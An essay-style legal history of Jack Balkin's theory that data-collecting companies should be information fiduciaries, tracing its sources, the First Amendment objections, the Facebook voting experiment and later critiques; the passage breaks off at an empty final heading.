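# The Origins of Jack Balkin's Theory of Information Fiduciaries, 2014 to 2016

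## Fiduciary duties, data privacy and free speech before 2014

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale Law School, proposed in 2014 that companies that collect personal data should owe their users some of the duties that doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. He called such companies information fiduciaries and developed the theory at length in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), an article in the UC Davis Law Review. The proposal drew on the old American law of trust and confidence and on the constitutional law of free speech, which hindered most attempts to use the law of trust and confidence to protect privacy.

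### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in the interest of another person who has entrusted them with something valuable, such as money, a legal case or a secret. Fiduciaries may owe several duties, three of which matter for Balkin's theory.

The duty of care is the duty to act competently and avoid harming the person who relies on you. A trustee managing a child's inheritance breaches it by investing all of it in a company he has not researched. The duty of confidentiality is the duty not to disclose, without permission, what you learned in the relationship. A doctor breaches it by telling a patient's employer about a diagnosis. The duty of loyalty is the duty not to use your position or information against the interests of the person who trusts you. A lawyer breaches it if she learns that her client plans to buy a piece of land, buys it first and resells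 it to him at a profit. Lawyers call this kind of disloyalty self-dealing, which means using what someone entrusted to you for your own benefit, at the risk of harming them.

Most commerce carries no fiduciary duties, and parties dealing at arm's length look after their own interests. A man selling a used car may not lie about the mileage, but he may ask as much as the buyer will pay, and he need not mention that a nearby dealer has the same model for less. Judge Benjamin Cardozo drew this contrast in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case, writing that a trustee must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place." The privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes this passage and traces his interest in the subject to the case.

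Patients have successfully sued doctors for breaching these duties by disclosing medical information, and in *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965) a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. In such cases, the doctor is typically held liable for saying something true. It is harder to say whether the law may also hold a company liable for passing on true facts about its customers.

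### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it covers statements of fact as well as opinions. A retailer that sells a list of its customers and their purchases tells the buyer something true. If that counts as speech, both a statute forbidding the sale and a law letting the customers sue over it restrict speech.

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2000) made a blunt and influential version of this objection in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*. He wrote that a right to information privacy is "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me." He was objecting to laws that bar private parties from communicating facts they already have. He set aside rules about the government's own files, restrictions the government imposes as an employer, and laws against snooping and eavesdropping, which limit how people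 gather information rather than what they say.

Volokh feared the precedent such laws would set, though he did not find the laws themselves repugnant and admitted that he would rather like the power to stop others from talking about him. Defenders of privacy law had argued that people own the facts about themselves, that trade in data is only commercial speech, that such facts are of no public concern, or that the government has a compelling interest in protecting dignity and safety. He thought courts would have to stretch existing doctrine to accept any of these arguments, which could then justify other speech restrictions just as well. If a court upheld a privacy law because the speech was of no public concern, a legislature could defend a ban on sexually themed speech in the same way. A university could likewise defend a campus speech code if a court had upheld a privacy law to protect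 a competing civil right.

Volokh allowed one large exception. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment does not prevent courts from enforcing a promise of confidentiality. Volokh extended this to implied promises and used it to explain why the state may bind doctors, lawyers and psychotherapists to confidentiality. Someone who offers to be your adviser, he argued, implicitly promises to be a confidential one. A grocer makes no such promise, since few shoppers expect the shop to keep their purchases secret. But Volokh tentatively accepted that a legislature could write a promise of confidentiality into specified kinds of transaction, provided the seller could openly disclaim it.

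That proviso limits how much the exception can protect users. An online company writes its own terms of service, so it can escape the duty by disclaiming confidentiality in a prominent notice. It has reason to do so whenever the data are worth more to it than the customers the notice would drive away. Volokh expected competition and the threat of scandal to make such firms keep their promises, but he offered no way to bind a firm that declined to make any.

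### *Sorrell v. IMS Health*

Eleven years later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) partly supported the objection. The case concerned pharmacies' records of which doctor wrote each prescription. Many pharmacies sold these records to firms known as data miners, which analyzed them and leased reports on each doctor's prescribing habits to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives, called detailers, used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and how to pitch a drug to them.

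Vermont passed a law against this practice in 2007. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the prescriber or let anyone use them to market drugs, and manufacturers could not use them for marketing. The law had many exceptions, including for health care research, law enforcement and educational messages to patients about treatment. Three data miners and an association of brand-name drug makers sued.

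Lower courts had split over laws of this type. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Hampshire, had upheld a similar law in that state, treating prescription data as a commodity with no more claim to constitutional protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three.

Justice Anthony Kennedy based his majority opinion on whom the law burdened. Researchers, journalists, insurers and the state could use the records, but detailers could not. Vermont could even have supplied the data to people campaigning for cheaper generic drugs. The legislature had also explained its motive in findings that the goals of drug marketing often conflicted with those of the state. Kennedy concluded that the law disfavored particular speakers because of what they had to say and was therefore subject to heightened scrutiny, which requires the government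 to give a strong justification for the restriction.

The Court rejected Vermont's justifications. The state claimed to protect doctors' confidentiality, but its law let pharmacies share the data with anyone for any purpose except marketing. It also claimed to protect public health and hold down costs, but it pursued those aims by making salespeople less persuasive, and a state may not suppress speech for fear that it will persuade. Doctors could already refuse to meet salespeople. The consent provision did not help Vermont's case, because the records of a doctor who withheld consent were still open to every user the state favored.

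The majority left open two questions important to privacy law. It said there was a "strong argument" that the prescription records were speech, and cited earlier holdings that creating and disseminating information is speech. But it declined to decide whether data of this kind might be an exception, because the law would have been unconstitutional even if the records were a mere commodity. Kennedy compared the statute to a ban on trade magazines buying ink, which would target speakers even though ink is not speech. The Court also declined to choose between strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and the milder test for commercial speech, because Vermont lost under either.

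Kennedy wrote that a statute allowing sale or disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances" would present a different case, and he gave the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, as his example. Oddly, a privacy law that restricts more communication may therefore be safer from constitutional challenge than one that restricts less, so long as it does not single out a disfavored speaker. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, saw no need for heightened scrutiny. In his view, Vermont had regulated a commercial enterprise, and the law affected expression only by depriving drug companies of data that could have sharpened their sales messages.

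*Sorrell* therefore confirmed less of Volokh's position than the vote suggests. It showed that a privacy law could fail on free-speech grounds, but it did not settle whether a broad, even-handed one would survive. The majority's reasoning did not depend on any relationship of trust between the pharmacies and the doctors whose records they sold.

### Information in other people's hands

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches, gave customers of such businesses little help. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then made threatening and obscene calls to her. She described a car to police, who traced it to Michael Lee Smith. At police request and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register, which records the numbers dialed from a line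 but not the conversation, at its central office. The device recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough, which helped police obtain a warrant to search the home.

Smith argued that using the pen register was a search. The Court disagreed by five votes to three, with Justice Lewis Powell taking no part. A search in the constitutional sense invades an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. The majority doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they know the phone company needs those numbers to connect calls and can record them. It added that even if Smith did expect secrecy, his expectation was not reasonable, because a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else takes the risk that the recipient will pass it to the police. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Court had applied it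 to bank records three years earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, and had said that it holds even if the customer trusted the bank to use the information only for a limited purpose.

In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the idea that telephone users voluntarily accept the risk that the numbers they dial will be disclosed. He wrote that people who cannot manage without a telephone have "no realistic alternative" to giving the company those numbers, and that someone who discloses a fact to a bank or phone company for one purpose need not expect it to be passed on for another. His argument applies at least as strongly to search engines and email.

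*Smith* governs what the police may obtain, and it does not stop a legislature from forbidding a phone company to sell its records. It matters to Balkin's theory because the majority assumed that people who disclose information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it on. Under fiduciary law, by contrast, a client who confides in a lawyer does not take that risk, because the law obliges the lawyer to keep the confidence.

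### Earlier proposals

Several writers had already thought of applying fiduciary ideas to personal data. Solove credits the late Ian Kerr, writing in 2001, as the earliest. The term itself had appeared eight years earlier, when Laudon used "Information Fiduciaries" as a section heading in *Markets and Privacy* (1993).

Kenneth Laudon, who taught at New York University's business school, used "information fiduciary" to mean something different. He wanted people to own the information about themselves and earn money from it. A credit card company could still use a customer's record to approve purchases, but to pass the record to a credit bureau it would have to sell it through a regulated national market and give the customer a share of the price. Since most people would have no time to trade, agents would take deposits of information, as banks take deposits of money, and seek the best return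 for a fee. Laudon called these agents information fiduciaries, and he thought the existing credit bureaus could supply them. *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1997) restated the scheme but called them information intermediaries. Their job was to get a good return on people's data, whereas Balkin's fiduciaries are the organizations that collect the data and have a duty not to misuse it.

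Kerr came much closer in an article on online service providers and their users, published in the *Canadian Business Law Journal*. Solove quotes his observation that some of these relationships "display all of the constituent elements of a fiduciary relationship." The claim depends on the facts of each relationship. Solove's account is therefore only partly wrong. Laudon used the term first, but Kerr may well have been the first to say that an online company could be a fiduciary for its own users.

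Solove reached a similar idea independently and took it further. In *The Digital Person*, Solove (2004) described an economy in which companies assemble detailed files on nearly everyone. He proposed that the law treat all collectors and users of personal information as fiduciaries of the people concerned, a proposal he called radical. His legal argument began with the factors courts weigh when deciding whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary. Most of them concern inequality between the parties in age, health, education or business experience, and Solove thought these clearly supported imposing a duty. The remaining factor is whether the weaker party entrusted something to the stronger.

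Solove acknowledged that customers entrust data to the companies they deal with, but not to a firm such as Acxiom, which gathers consumer data and sells it to marketers, and which many of the people in its files have never heard of. He conceded that covering such firms would be "a significant expansion" of fiduciary law, though he thought the law flexible enough to make it. The difficulty seems greater than he allowed. Almost every dealing between a consumer and a large company involves unequal knowledge and power, yet most such dealings remain at arm's length. Entrustment is much of what distinguishes a trustee from a party that is merely stronger. Solove has since explained that he meant to adapt concepts from fiduciary law rather than apply its existing rules directly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

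Balkin very likely knew this proposal, since he was one of the two general editors of the series in which the book appeared, and Solove thanks him in the acknowledgments. But he could not have taken a defense against Volokh from it. Solove does not raise the free-speech objection in the passage on fiduciary duties, as he reprints it, and the only heading in the book that mentions the First Amendment is in a chapter on public records. Kerr's observation, as Solove reports it, is about the elements of the relationship, not speech, and in any case the First Amendment does not bind Canadian lawmakers. Laudon mentioned the amendment in passing but did not ask whether limits on the sale of data restrict speech. Yet his plan would have outlawed most transfers of personal data outside a single official market, on the theory that people own the facts about themselves. This was one of the theories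 Volokh later singled out as a threat to free speech.

Volokh himself came closest to a solution when he accepted that the state may require doctors and lawyers to keep confidences, but he based that duty on a promise they were free not to make. Balkin (2015), in the abstract to a draft of *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, based it instead on their relationship with patients and clients.

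## The blog post of March 2014

Balkin had taken that step a year earlier on his blog, Balkinization. In a short post dated 5 March 2014, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, he wrote that he introduces the concept when he teaches free speech and privacy, to explain what is at stake. He appears to have written no other post on the subject that year. When he put a draft of his article online in 2015, he traced the theory to this post alone.

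The article came out in April 2016, two years after Balkin introduced the theory. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor and critic of the theory, wrote in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that Balkin had been developing it for about five years, which puts its start around 2014.

### From assets to information

Balkin begins with an ordinary fiduciary, who manages someone else's assets. He names only two duties, care and loyalty, and adds that loyalty usually rules out conflicts of interest and may require the fiduciary to tell the other person how he is managing the assets.

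Balkin then supposes that the asset is information, meaning personal or sensitive facts about someone and any intellectual property that person owns. This brings in confidentiality, which he later treated as a separate duty, because someone who holds your information can betray you by disclosing it as well as by using it. The duty comes from the relationship, whoever owns the facts, so Balkin does not have to claim, as Laudon did, that people own the facts about themselves.

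Balkin observes that malpractice law already treats lawyers, doctors and accountants as information fiduciaries. The First Amendment does not bar a client's suit against a professional who betrays a confidence, even though a stranger might be free to publish the same facts.

Balkin then asks what would change if online companies had the same status. For example, a woman might have kept ten years of email with a company whose terms promise not to share her messages with advertisers. If the company deals with her at arm's length, that promise is her only protection, and the company may have reserved the right to change its terms after giving notice. If it sends the notice and she ignores it, she loses the protection. If the company is an information fiduciary, it has a duty not to use her information against her interests, even if its terms don't mention one.

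Courts could recognize this duty themselves, or a legislature or agency could define it, as they often have for the professions. The company would also have to consider whether its use of her data created a conflict of interest, and it might have to tell her how it was using the data. Police might need a warrant to get sensitive information from the company.

How much she gains depends on whether she can waive the duty. Balkin mentions waiver only in a parenthesis, saying that a company might keep some right to disclose if the duty permits consent. If clicking "agree" on new terms counts as consent, the company can use its contract to recover most of what the duty took away. Volokh's proposal had the same weakness, since it let sellers disclaim confidentiality. But a duty that no consent could lift would be unworkable, because patients often want their doctors to send records to a specialist.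 Balkin does not say what sort of consent would be enough.

### Four qualifications

Balkin thinks deciding which companies to cover is a practical question that should be answered by analogy. He asks whether certain online businesses are so important to people's lives, and require so much trust, that the law should treat them as it treats professionals. He qualifies his answer in four ways.

Balkin argues that the duties should vary with the service and with the dependence it encourages, so Facebook and Google need not owe their users the same duties that a pediatrician or psychotherapist owes patients. Because such companies rely on trade secrets, he adds, their duties of candor and the limits on their self-dealing "might be importantly different." This is a large concession, because for the companies that hold the most data, he is prepared to loosen two of the main protections users would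 gain from fiduciary status: a ban on self-dealing and a duty to explain how the company uses data.

Balkin's test is the kind of service a company offers and the trust and dependence that go with it, rather than size or market share, so a small company might qualify as an information fiduciary and a large one might not. In antitrust law, by contrast, the test is sometimes whether a company controls an essential facility, meaning something its rivals need in order to compete. In telecommunications law, it is whether a company is a common carrier, which must serve all comers. Balkin's approach stays close to existing fiduciary law, which binds a solo lawyer as firmly as a large firm. But it does little about market power itself, which was later one of the criticisms made by Pozen and his co-author Lina Khan.

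Balkin also does not want a single rule for all online services. He says that there are many kinds of search engine, and that an application should not become a fiduciary merely because it has a search function.

Because of that variety, Balkin adds a last qualification. Legislatures and courts may struggle to draw the line, and companies will keep inventing services that nobody has foreseen. The government might instead offer benefits, such as tax incentives or legal immunities, to companies that designate themselves information fiduciaries. Balkin credits the suggestion to Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, and links it to older proposals for governing online games.

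### A model from virtual worlds

The games were those in which thousands of players share an imaginary world. In *The Right to Play* (2004), Edward Castronova, who taught telecommunications at Indiana University, worried that players who traded magic wands and gold pieces for real dollars were turning these worlds into extensions of the ordinary economy. He took his remedy from company law. When a state charters a corporation, it agrees to treat the business as a separate legal person, so that investors risk only the money they put in. Castronova wanted states to similarly charter virtual worlds as fictional places, a process he called interration, from the Latin word for earth.

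Inside a chartered world, the owner's terms would govern and outside courts would mostly not intervene. In return, the owner would have to keep the game's economy strictly separate from the real one or risk losing the charter. The charter was not meant to protect players' privacy, and Castronova thought the state would probably require owners to keep reliable data on every player's identity.

In *Virtual Liberty*, Balkin (2004) kept the exchange of privileges for duties but used it to protect players from owners. He thought interration mattered most for the large commercial worlds that Castronova would have left without charters, because the most people would gather there and the owners would have reason to censor them. Governments would let owners choose among several sets of rules, much as a business can choose between a partnership and a corporation. Under one of them, the owner would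 have to respect players' property and privacy and provide public spaces for free expression.

The owner could not undo these basic rights through its software or its terms of service. Balkin also wanted the law to require some consultation with players, and their approval, before an owner changed the basic rules. Otherwise an owner could rewrite its terms and treat everyone who kept playing as having agreed. Balkin therefore addressed the problem of waiver more fully in 2004 than in 2014.

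Balkin was less successful in finding a reward for the owners. Castronova had suggested tax breaks. Balkin preferred immunity from lawsuits over what players said to or about one another, which would also remove an owner's motive to censor them. But he acknowledged that owners probably had much of this immunity already. Under Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. Balkin thought this protection was incomplete, but a company that already has most of a benefit will not accept heavy duties to get the rest. The 2014 post has the same problem, and it mentions immunities without saying which ones.

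### Zittrain and the Facebook election

Three months after the post, Zittrain brought the idea to a general audience in The New Republic with *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (2014). The article started from an experiment on American voters that Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) had reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

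On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, the researchers randomly divided the adult American users who visited Facebook into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted," a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

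Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to find out who had voted. Users who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group. The message without pictures made no measurable difference. The 0.39-point estimate has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points.

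The researchers estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, or 340,000 in all. Zittrain gives the first figure correctly but then refers to "an additional 340,000 votes," which would make the total 400,000. The error does not affect his argument, since either total is far larger than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

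A repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election gave a similar result. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that messages on Facebook produced about 270,000 extra votes, 90,000 of them directly. In the simplest comparison, the difference between the treated and untreated groups was not statistically significant, and it became so only when the researchers took account of whether people had voted in 2010.

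Zittrain then asks the reader to imagine that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, favors one candidate in a close race. Facebook can predict users' politics from the pages they like, so Zuckerberg has it show the voting prompt to tens of millions of people but not to those unsympathetic to his views, and his candidate wins. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering, meaning that a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda.

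Neither experiment tested this, since both assigned the messages at random. A partisan prompt might also be less efficient than the totals suggest, because most of the extra votes came through close friends, who may not share the politics of the person who saw the message. Even so, a small advantage could decide an election as close as Florida's.

Zittrain doubted that the usual checks would work. Users might abandon a company they caught doing this, but nobody knows what an untouched news feed would look like, and the people with the most reason to complain would never learn that a prompt existed. The companies' terms already let them arrange feeds as they please. He also opposed a law against the practice, because he thought companies have a First Amendment right to choose how they present content. Instead, he proposed enticing them to become information fiduciaries, and he credited Balkin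 and quoted the post.

Balkin suggested three duties. Companies might have to automatically record when they shared a user's data with another company or put the data to a new use. They would also let users switch off personalization and see their results without it. Under the third duty, which he considered the most important, companies would not personalize content using formulas based on their own ideological goals.

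The last duty would forbid what Zuckerberg does in the example, but it stretches Balkin's idea. A lawyer who sells a client's secret harms that client, whereas a reminder to vote does no obvious harm to a supporter of Zuckerberg's candidate. Most of the damage falls on the other candidate and the public. Only the users he chose not to remind have something like a client's complaint, because the company used what it knew about them against their side.

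Zittrain compared the voluntary part of his proposal to the choice open to people who recommend stocks and bonds. They can work as investment advisers, who must not put their own interests above their clients', or as brokers, who at the time had no such duty. He admitted that brokers go by confusing titles such as "financial consultant," and he advised readers to ask whether the person handling their savings is a fiduciary. This partly undercuts his proposal, because users of a social network would have to be just as alert. That June, Brookings' *Facebook, Elections, & Ethics* called the proposal "a big ask" for companies that owe their success to secret algorithms. Zittrain had tried to address that worry by letting companies keep their formulas secret as long as they left out certain ingredients.

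### The grand bargain

Balkin and Zittrain later developed the voluntary scheme together. The Atlantic described their unpublished paper in May 2016, in *How the U.S. Could Regulate Facebook*. On 3 October it published their own article, *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (Balkin and Zittrain, 2016), which set out what each side would give. Balkin posted long extracts on his blog the same day under the title *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy*.

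Companies that joined would guarantee security and privacy, and disclose breaches. They would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against users or abuse their trust, and would pass data only to others who accepted similar rules. The article's examples include Zittrain's election reminder and a mapping service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid it $20.

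In return, federal law would override many of the state and local laws that apply to the companies. The model was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields online services from liability for their users' copyright violations if they follow certain procedures. Congress would pass a similar "Digital Millennium Privacy Act", and companies that declined the offer would remain subject to state law. Balkin wanted to make a similar offer to companies that use algorithms in finance, marketing and hiring.

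This offer was a better incentive than the unnamed immunities of 2014, because companies did not already have what it promised and some wanted it. Microsoft had said it was open to a federal privacy law that replaced conflicting state ones. Balkin and Zittrain argued that users need not lose any right a state had already given them, since a company might prefer one strict national standard to many conflicting ones. But if new abuses appeared, a state could do less to protect users of the companies that joined. A company that state law hardly burdened would also have little reason to accept the offer.

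The technology site Techdirt put the offer to its readers in *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?*, and many of them rejected it, mostly out of distrust of companies and government. One commenter objected more specifically that existing fiduciaries can look to a long history of custom and litigation to learn what acting against a client's interests means, while a search engine has no such history. Balkin's view that duties should vary with the service makes the problem harder, because lawmakers would have to work out a standard for each kind of company.

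The bargain also brought Balkin closer to Volokh's position than the post had, because a company that accepts fiduciary status promises to keep its users' confidences, and Volokh had agreed that the state may enforce such promises. But a company that doesn't accept the status owes its users nothing under this scheme, and the companies that profit most from using data against their users have the most reason to refuse it.

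## The comparison with doctors and lawyers, 2015 to 2016

Balkin's case for binding companies that would decline fiduciary status rests on a comparison with doctors and lawyers. He developed the comparison between the blog post and the grand bargain, and presented it on 12 March 2015 in the James B. McClatchy Lecture on the First Amendment at UC Davis. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Jack Balkin Delivers Central Valley Foundation First Amendment Lecture*, he used Facebook, Uber and Google as examples and said that online media that create relationships of trust "take on greater duties than they would if they were perfect strangers."

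Balkin announced a draft of the article on his blog on 16 October 2015, and the UC Davis Law Review published it in April 2016, starting at page 1183 of volume 49. Balkin defines an information fiduciary as a person or business that owes someone "special duties with respect to the information they obtain" because of their relationship. The Canadian Bar Association's *Data Fiduciaries and Privacy Protection in the Digital Age* quotes this definition and argues for bringing the idea into Canadian privacy law.

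The definition bases the duties on a relationship but does not specify which relationships create them. A shopper has a relationship with a grocer, for example. Balkin uses the comparison with the professions to identify the relationships that create these duties.

### The steps of the argument

Balkin starts with the position of a professional's client. A patient lacks the training to judge her doctor's advice and cannot easily monitor what he does. Doctors also expect and encourage patients to trust them. She therefore has to give him facts that he could use against her, and the law imposes duties on him because she cannot protect herself.

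In Balkin's view, people who use online services are in much the same position as the clients of doctors and lawyers. The companies keep their operations secret and encourage users to trust them, while users do not understand how a company will use their information and cannot check. Balkin (2018) restated the point in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, citing the article. He wrote that a fiduciary is not transparent to its clients, although they are transparent to it, and that clients rely on it for a service they could not easily perform themselves. Balkin concludes that the law may impose similar duties on the companies. Solove, on his TeachPrivacy blog, quotes the article's summary of these as duties not to "harm the interests of the people" whose data the companies handle.

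Patients and users lack knowledge for different reasons, however. A patient could read her entire medical file and still not know whether the treatment was right. A search engine's user is ignorant partly because the company hides what it does, and disclosure might fix that. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), Balkin gave a better reason for thinking it would not. He argued that people cannot value the data they give up, because facts that look trivial on their own, such as how fast someone types, can reveal a great deal when combined. If he is right, users could not judge the risk even if a company disclosed everything.

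### Why the duties are narrower than a doctor's

The 2014 post had already allowed for lighter duties, and the article explains why. In his 2018 restatement, Balkin points to three differences. Many online companies, unlike doctors, make their living from people's data, and the income pays for services that users get free. Search engine and social network companies also want people to express themselves in public as much as possible, even if some later regret it, because the companies index and analyze what people post. And patients expect a doctor to warn them about risks to their health, but people don't expect such thorough care from a search engine.

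The last difference is a good reason for a lighter duty of care. The other two are less persuasive because they describe the conflict of interest that makes users vulnerable. If a doctor sold patients' records to pay for free appointments, that would not be a good reason to relax his duties.

Users' expectations are also an unstable standard. According to the article, whether a company has breached users' trust depends on what "we would reasonably consider unexpected or abusive" for that kind of service. People who are used to tracking may no longer find it unexpected. The word "reasonably" allows a judge to demand more of a company than its users have learned to put up with, but it doesn't specify how much more. At a minimum, Balkin says, companies may not behave like con artists, who win people's trust to get information and then use it against them.

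Balkin's list of duties changed over the same years. His 2014 post named only loyalty and care. In the 2015 abstract he wrote of "fiduciary duties of trust and confidence" without dividing them up. By 2018, in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, he listed care, confidentiality and loyalty as the three major duties. This three-part list may date from the article, since Andrew Tuch cites pages 1205 to 1209 of the article for all three duties in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). But Tuch also cites a later lecture by Balkin for the same point, so the citation does not establish when Balkin first listed all three.

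### One company's records, four uses

Balkin used Uber as an example in both the lecture and the article, and a ride-hailing company is a good test of what the duties would require. Suppose such a company records the times and addresses of every trip a woman takes.

A ride-hailing company may use a passenger's location to send her a car, since she gave it for that purpose. To do so, the company has to tell the driver where she is. Balkin wrote in 2018 that a fiduciary may disclose data only to people who accept similar duties, so the company would have to require its drivers to keep her location to themselves.

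Now suppose she is a journalist who has criticized the company, and it tries to embarrass her by publishing records of her late-night trips. The theory clearly forbids this. She disclosed the trips to get a ride, and the company is using them to hurt her for its own benefit, which breaches confidentiality and loyalty. The accuracy of the records is no defense. A clause in the privacy policy that permits publication is no defense either, because Balkin would hold companies to good faith whatever their policies say.

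The theory is harder to apply to advertising. Balkin does not think that collecting data and showing targeted advertisements is disloyal in itself, so the company could let a restaurant pay to reach people who often travel to its street. But he would forbid manipulation, by which he means preying on people's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge to benefit yourself and leave them worse off. If the woman's trips show that she attends meetings for gambling addicts, and the company sells a casino the chance to advertise to her, that is manipulation. If she has just visited a pawnshop and the advertiser is an expensive lender, the advertisement might be manipulation or an offer she is glad to have, and the theory does not say how to tell which.

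In 2015, Balkin tied the duties to the nature of the service and the customer's reasonable expectations, which left it similarly unclear whether the company could sell the records outright. Under his 2018 rule, the duties "run with the data," so the company may not sell to a data broker that refuses to accept them. The rule is less clear when the buyer does accept them. An insurer might promise to keep the records secret and then use them to charge the woman more because she travels at night. That looks disloyal, but the insurer can reply that pricing risk is its ordinary business.

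Balkin applied the 2018 rule to Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist working for the firm, used a personality quiz to obtain the data of 300,000 people who logged in and of their Facebook friends, an estimated 87 million people. The firm used the data to build psychological profiles and target political advertisements. Balkin concluded that Facebook had breached all three duties. It had not vetted its partners carefully or made sure that they accepted duties like its own, and when it found out what had happened, it did too little to get the data back.

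### Does Facebook resemble a doctor?

Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, wrote that the theory had until then met "essentially zero critical pushback." They doubted the comparison itself, writing in their *Symposium* post on the Law and Political Economy blog that doctors and lawyers apply specialist judgment to each client's problem, whereas Facebook gives people access to a communications network. A doctor also needs sensitive facts to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to follow people around the web to deliver their messages. It collects the data because it has chosen to require it in exchange for its service.

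This objection is much stronger against Facebook than against the ride-hailing company, which cannot send a car without knowing where the rider is. The comparison with a doctor seems to work best for data that a service needs to function. But people may need protection most for other data, which they would not have handed over if the company had let them choose.

In *Platforms as Trustees*, Haupt (2020) replied to Khan and Pozen by comparing platforms to trustees instead of doctors and lawyers. She saw the spread of fiduciary ideas as a search for accountability where public law is absent or has failed. A trustee owes duties because he controls something for another person's benefit, and he does not need to have a profession or give advice. If platforms are like trustees, it does not matter that Facebook lacks a doctor's expertise.

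A trustee usually holds property that someone deliberately entrusted to him. Khan and Pozen cite surveys suggesting that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits. It is hard to entrust data to a company without knowing that the company has it. Balkin can answer that this ignorance makes users more vulnerable, which strengthens the case for a duty. That is a good argument for regulating Facebook, but it relies on users' vulnerability rather than their trust, as Solove's 2004 proposal largely did.

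### Loyalty and advertising

Khan and Pozen's more damaging objection concerns how Facebook makes money. Advertisers pay Facebook, and it earns more when people spend longer on the site. Addictive and divisive material helps keep them there. A company loyal to its users would make the site less addictive and protect their privacy better, but both changes would reduce its profits. Khan and Pozen could not see how Facebook could put users first without ending advertising based on people's behavior, a step Balkin had ruled out.

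Tuch replied that the law often imposes fiduciary duties on people with strong reasons to serve themselves, such as asset managers, and that this temptation is often why the duties are needed. Companies that cannot meet the standard today would have to change. He conceded that very strict duties might cut off some of their income, but thought that Khan and Pozen, who wanted fundamental reform, should welcome that.

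Tuch is right that self-interest does not rule out fiduciary duties, but it is still difficult to define disloyalty precisely enough to enforce. *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, an essay on the same blog, contrasts platforms that recommend content with older fiduciaries. A trustee can manage a fund without buying its assets for himself, and most doctors have no financial stake in the drugs they prescribe, so a ban on self-dealing interferes little with their work. A social network has a stake in every post it shows, because its income depends on holding people's attention. A judge would have to decide whether it showed a post because the user would value it or because it would keep her scrolling, and often both would be true.

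Balkin's account of how much his proposal would change also shifted. In 2018 he described targeted advertising as a perpetual conflict of interest that the law should limit but not abolish. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), his reply to critics, he wrote that his proposal would transform existing business models. The two statements are compatible if banning manipulation would remove a large share of advertising income, but nobody can tell whether it would without a more precise definition of manipulation.

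### Directors and shareholders

Khan and Pozen also argued that directors could not be loyal to both users and shareholders. Facebook and similar companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act in the interests of shareholders. By Tuch's account, Khan and Pozen considered four ways to resolve the conflict. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought Delaware law was an obstacle. Directors could decide that treating users well benefits shareholders in the long run, but Facebook's conduct suggested that its board did not believe this. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, which Balkin had not proposed. Or the duties to users could give way whenever they seriously threatened the company's value, but then little would remain of those duties.

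Tuch answered that Khan and Pozen had confused the company with its directors. Under Balkin's proposal, the company would owe duties to users, while its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Delaware law requires directors to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock are both Delaware corporations that owe fiduciary duties to customers, and BlackRock was managing $8.68 trillion for them at the end of 2020.

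Tuch's argument is more convincing where the duty is clear. If the law forbids the ride-hailing company to sell its records, a director may not order the sale, even to benefit shareholders. Where the duty is vague, as it is for much advertising, directors can stay within the law and still choose the interpretation that earns the company more. Serwin, Richards and colleagues describe Tuch's answer as partial in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*.

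Balkin may at first have been less sure that his fiduciary model was compatible with directors' duties to shareholders. According to Khan and Pozen, he told them that lawmakers would have to curtail those duties in important respects. In 2020, however, he wrote that the model was fully consistent with them. He also rejected Khan and Pozen's fear that the model would distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring the largest companies, and argued that reformers should pursue both approaches. He thought competition alone would not be enough, because twelve competing Facebooks would all still harvest their users' data.

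### Companies outside the relationship

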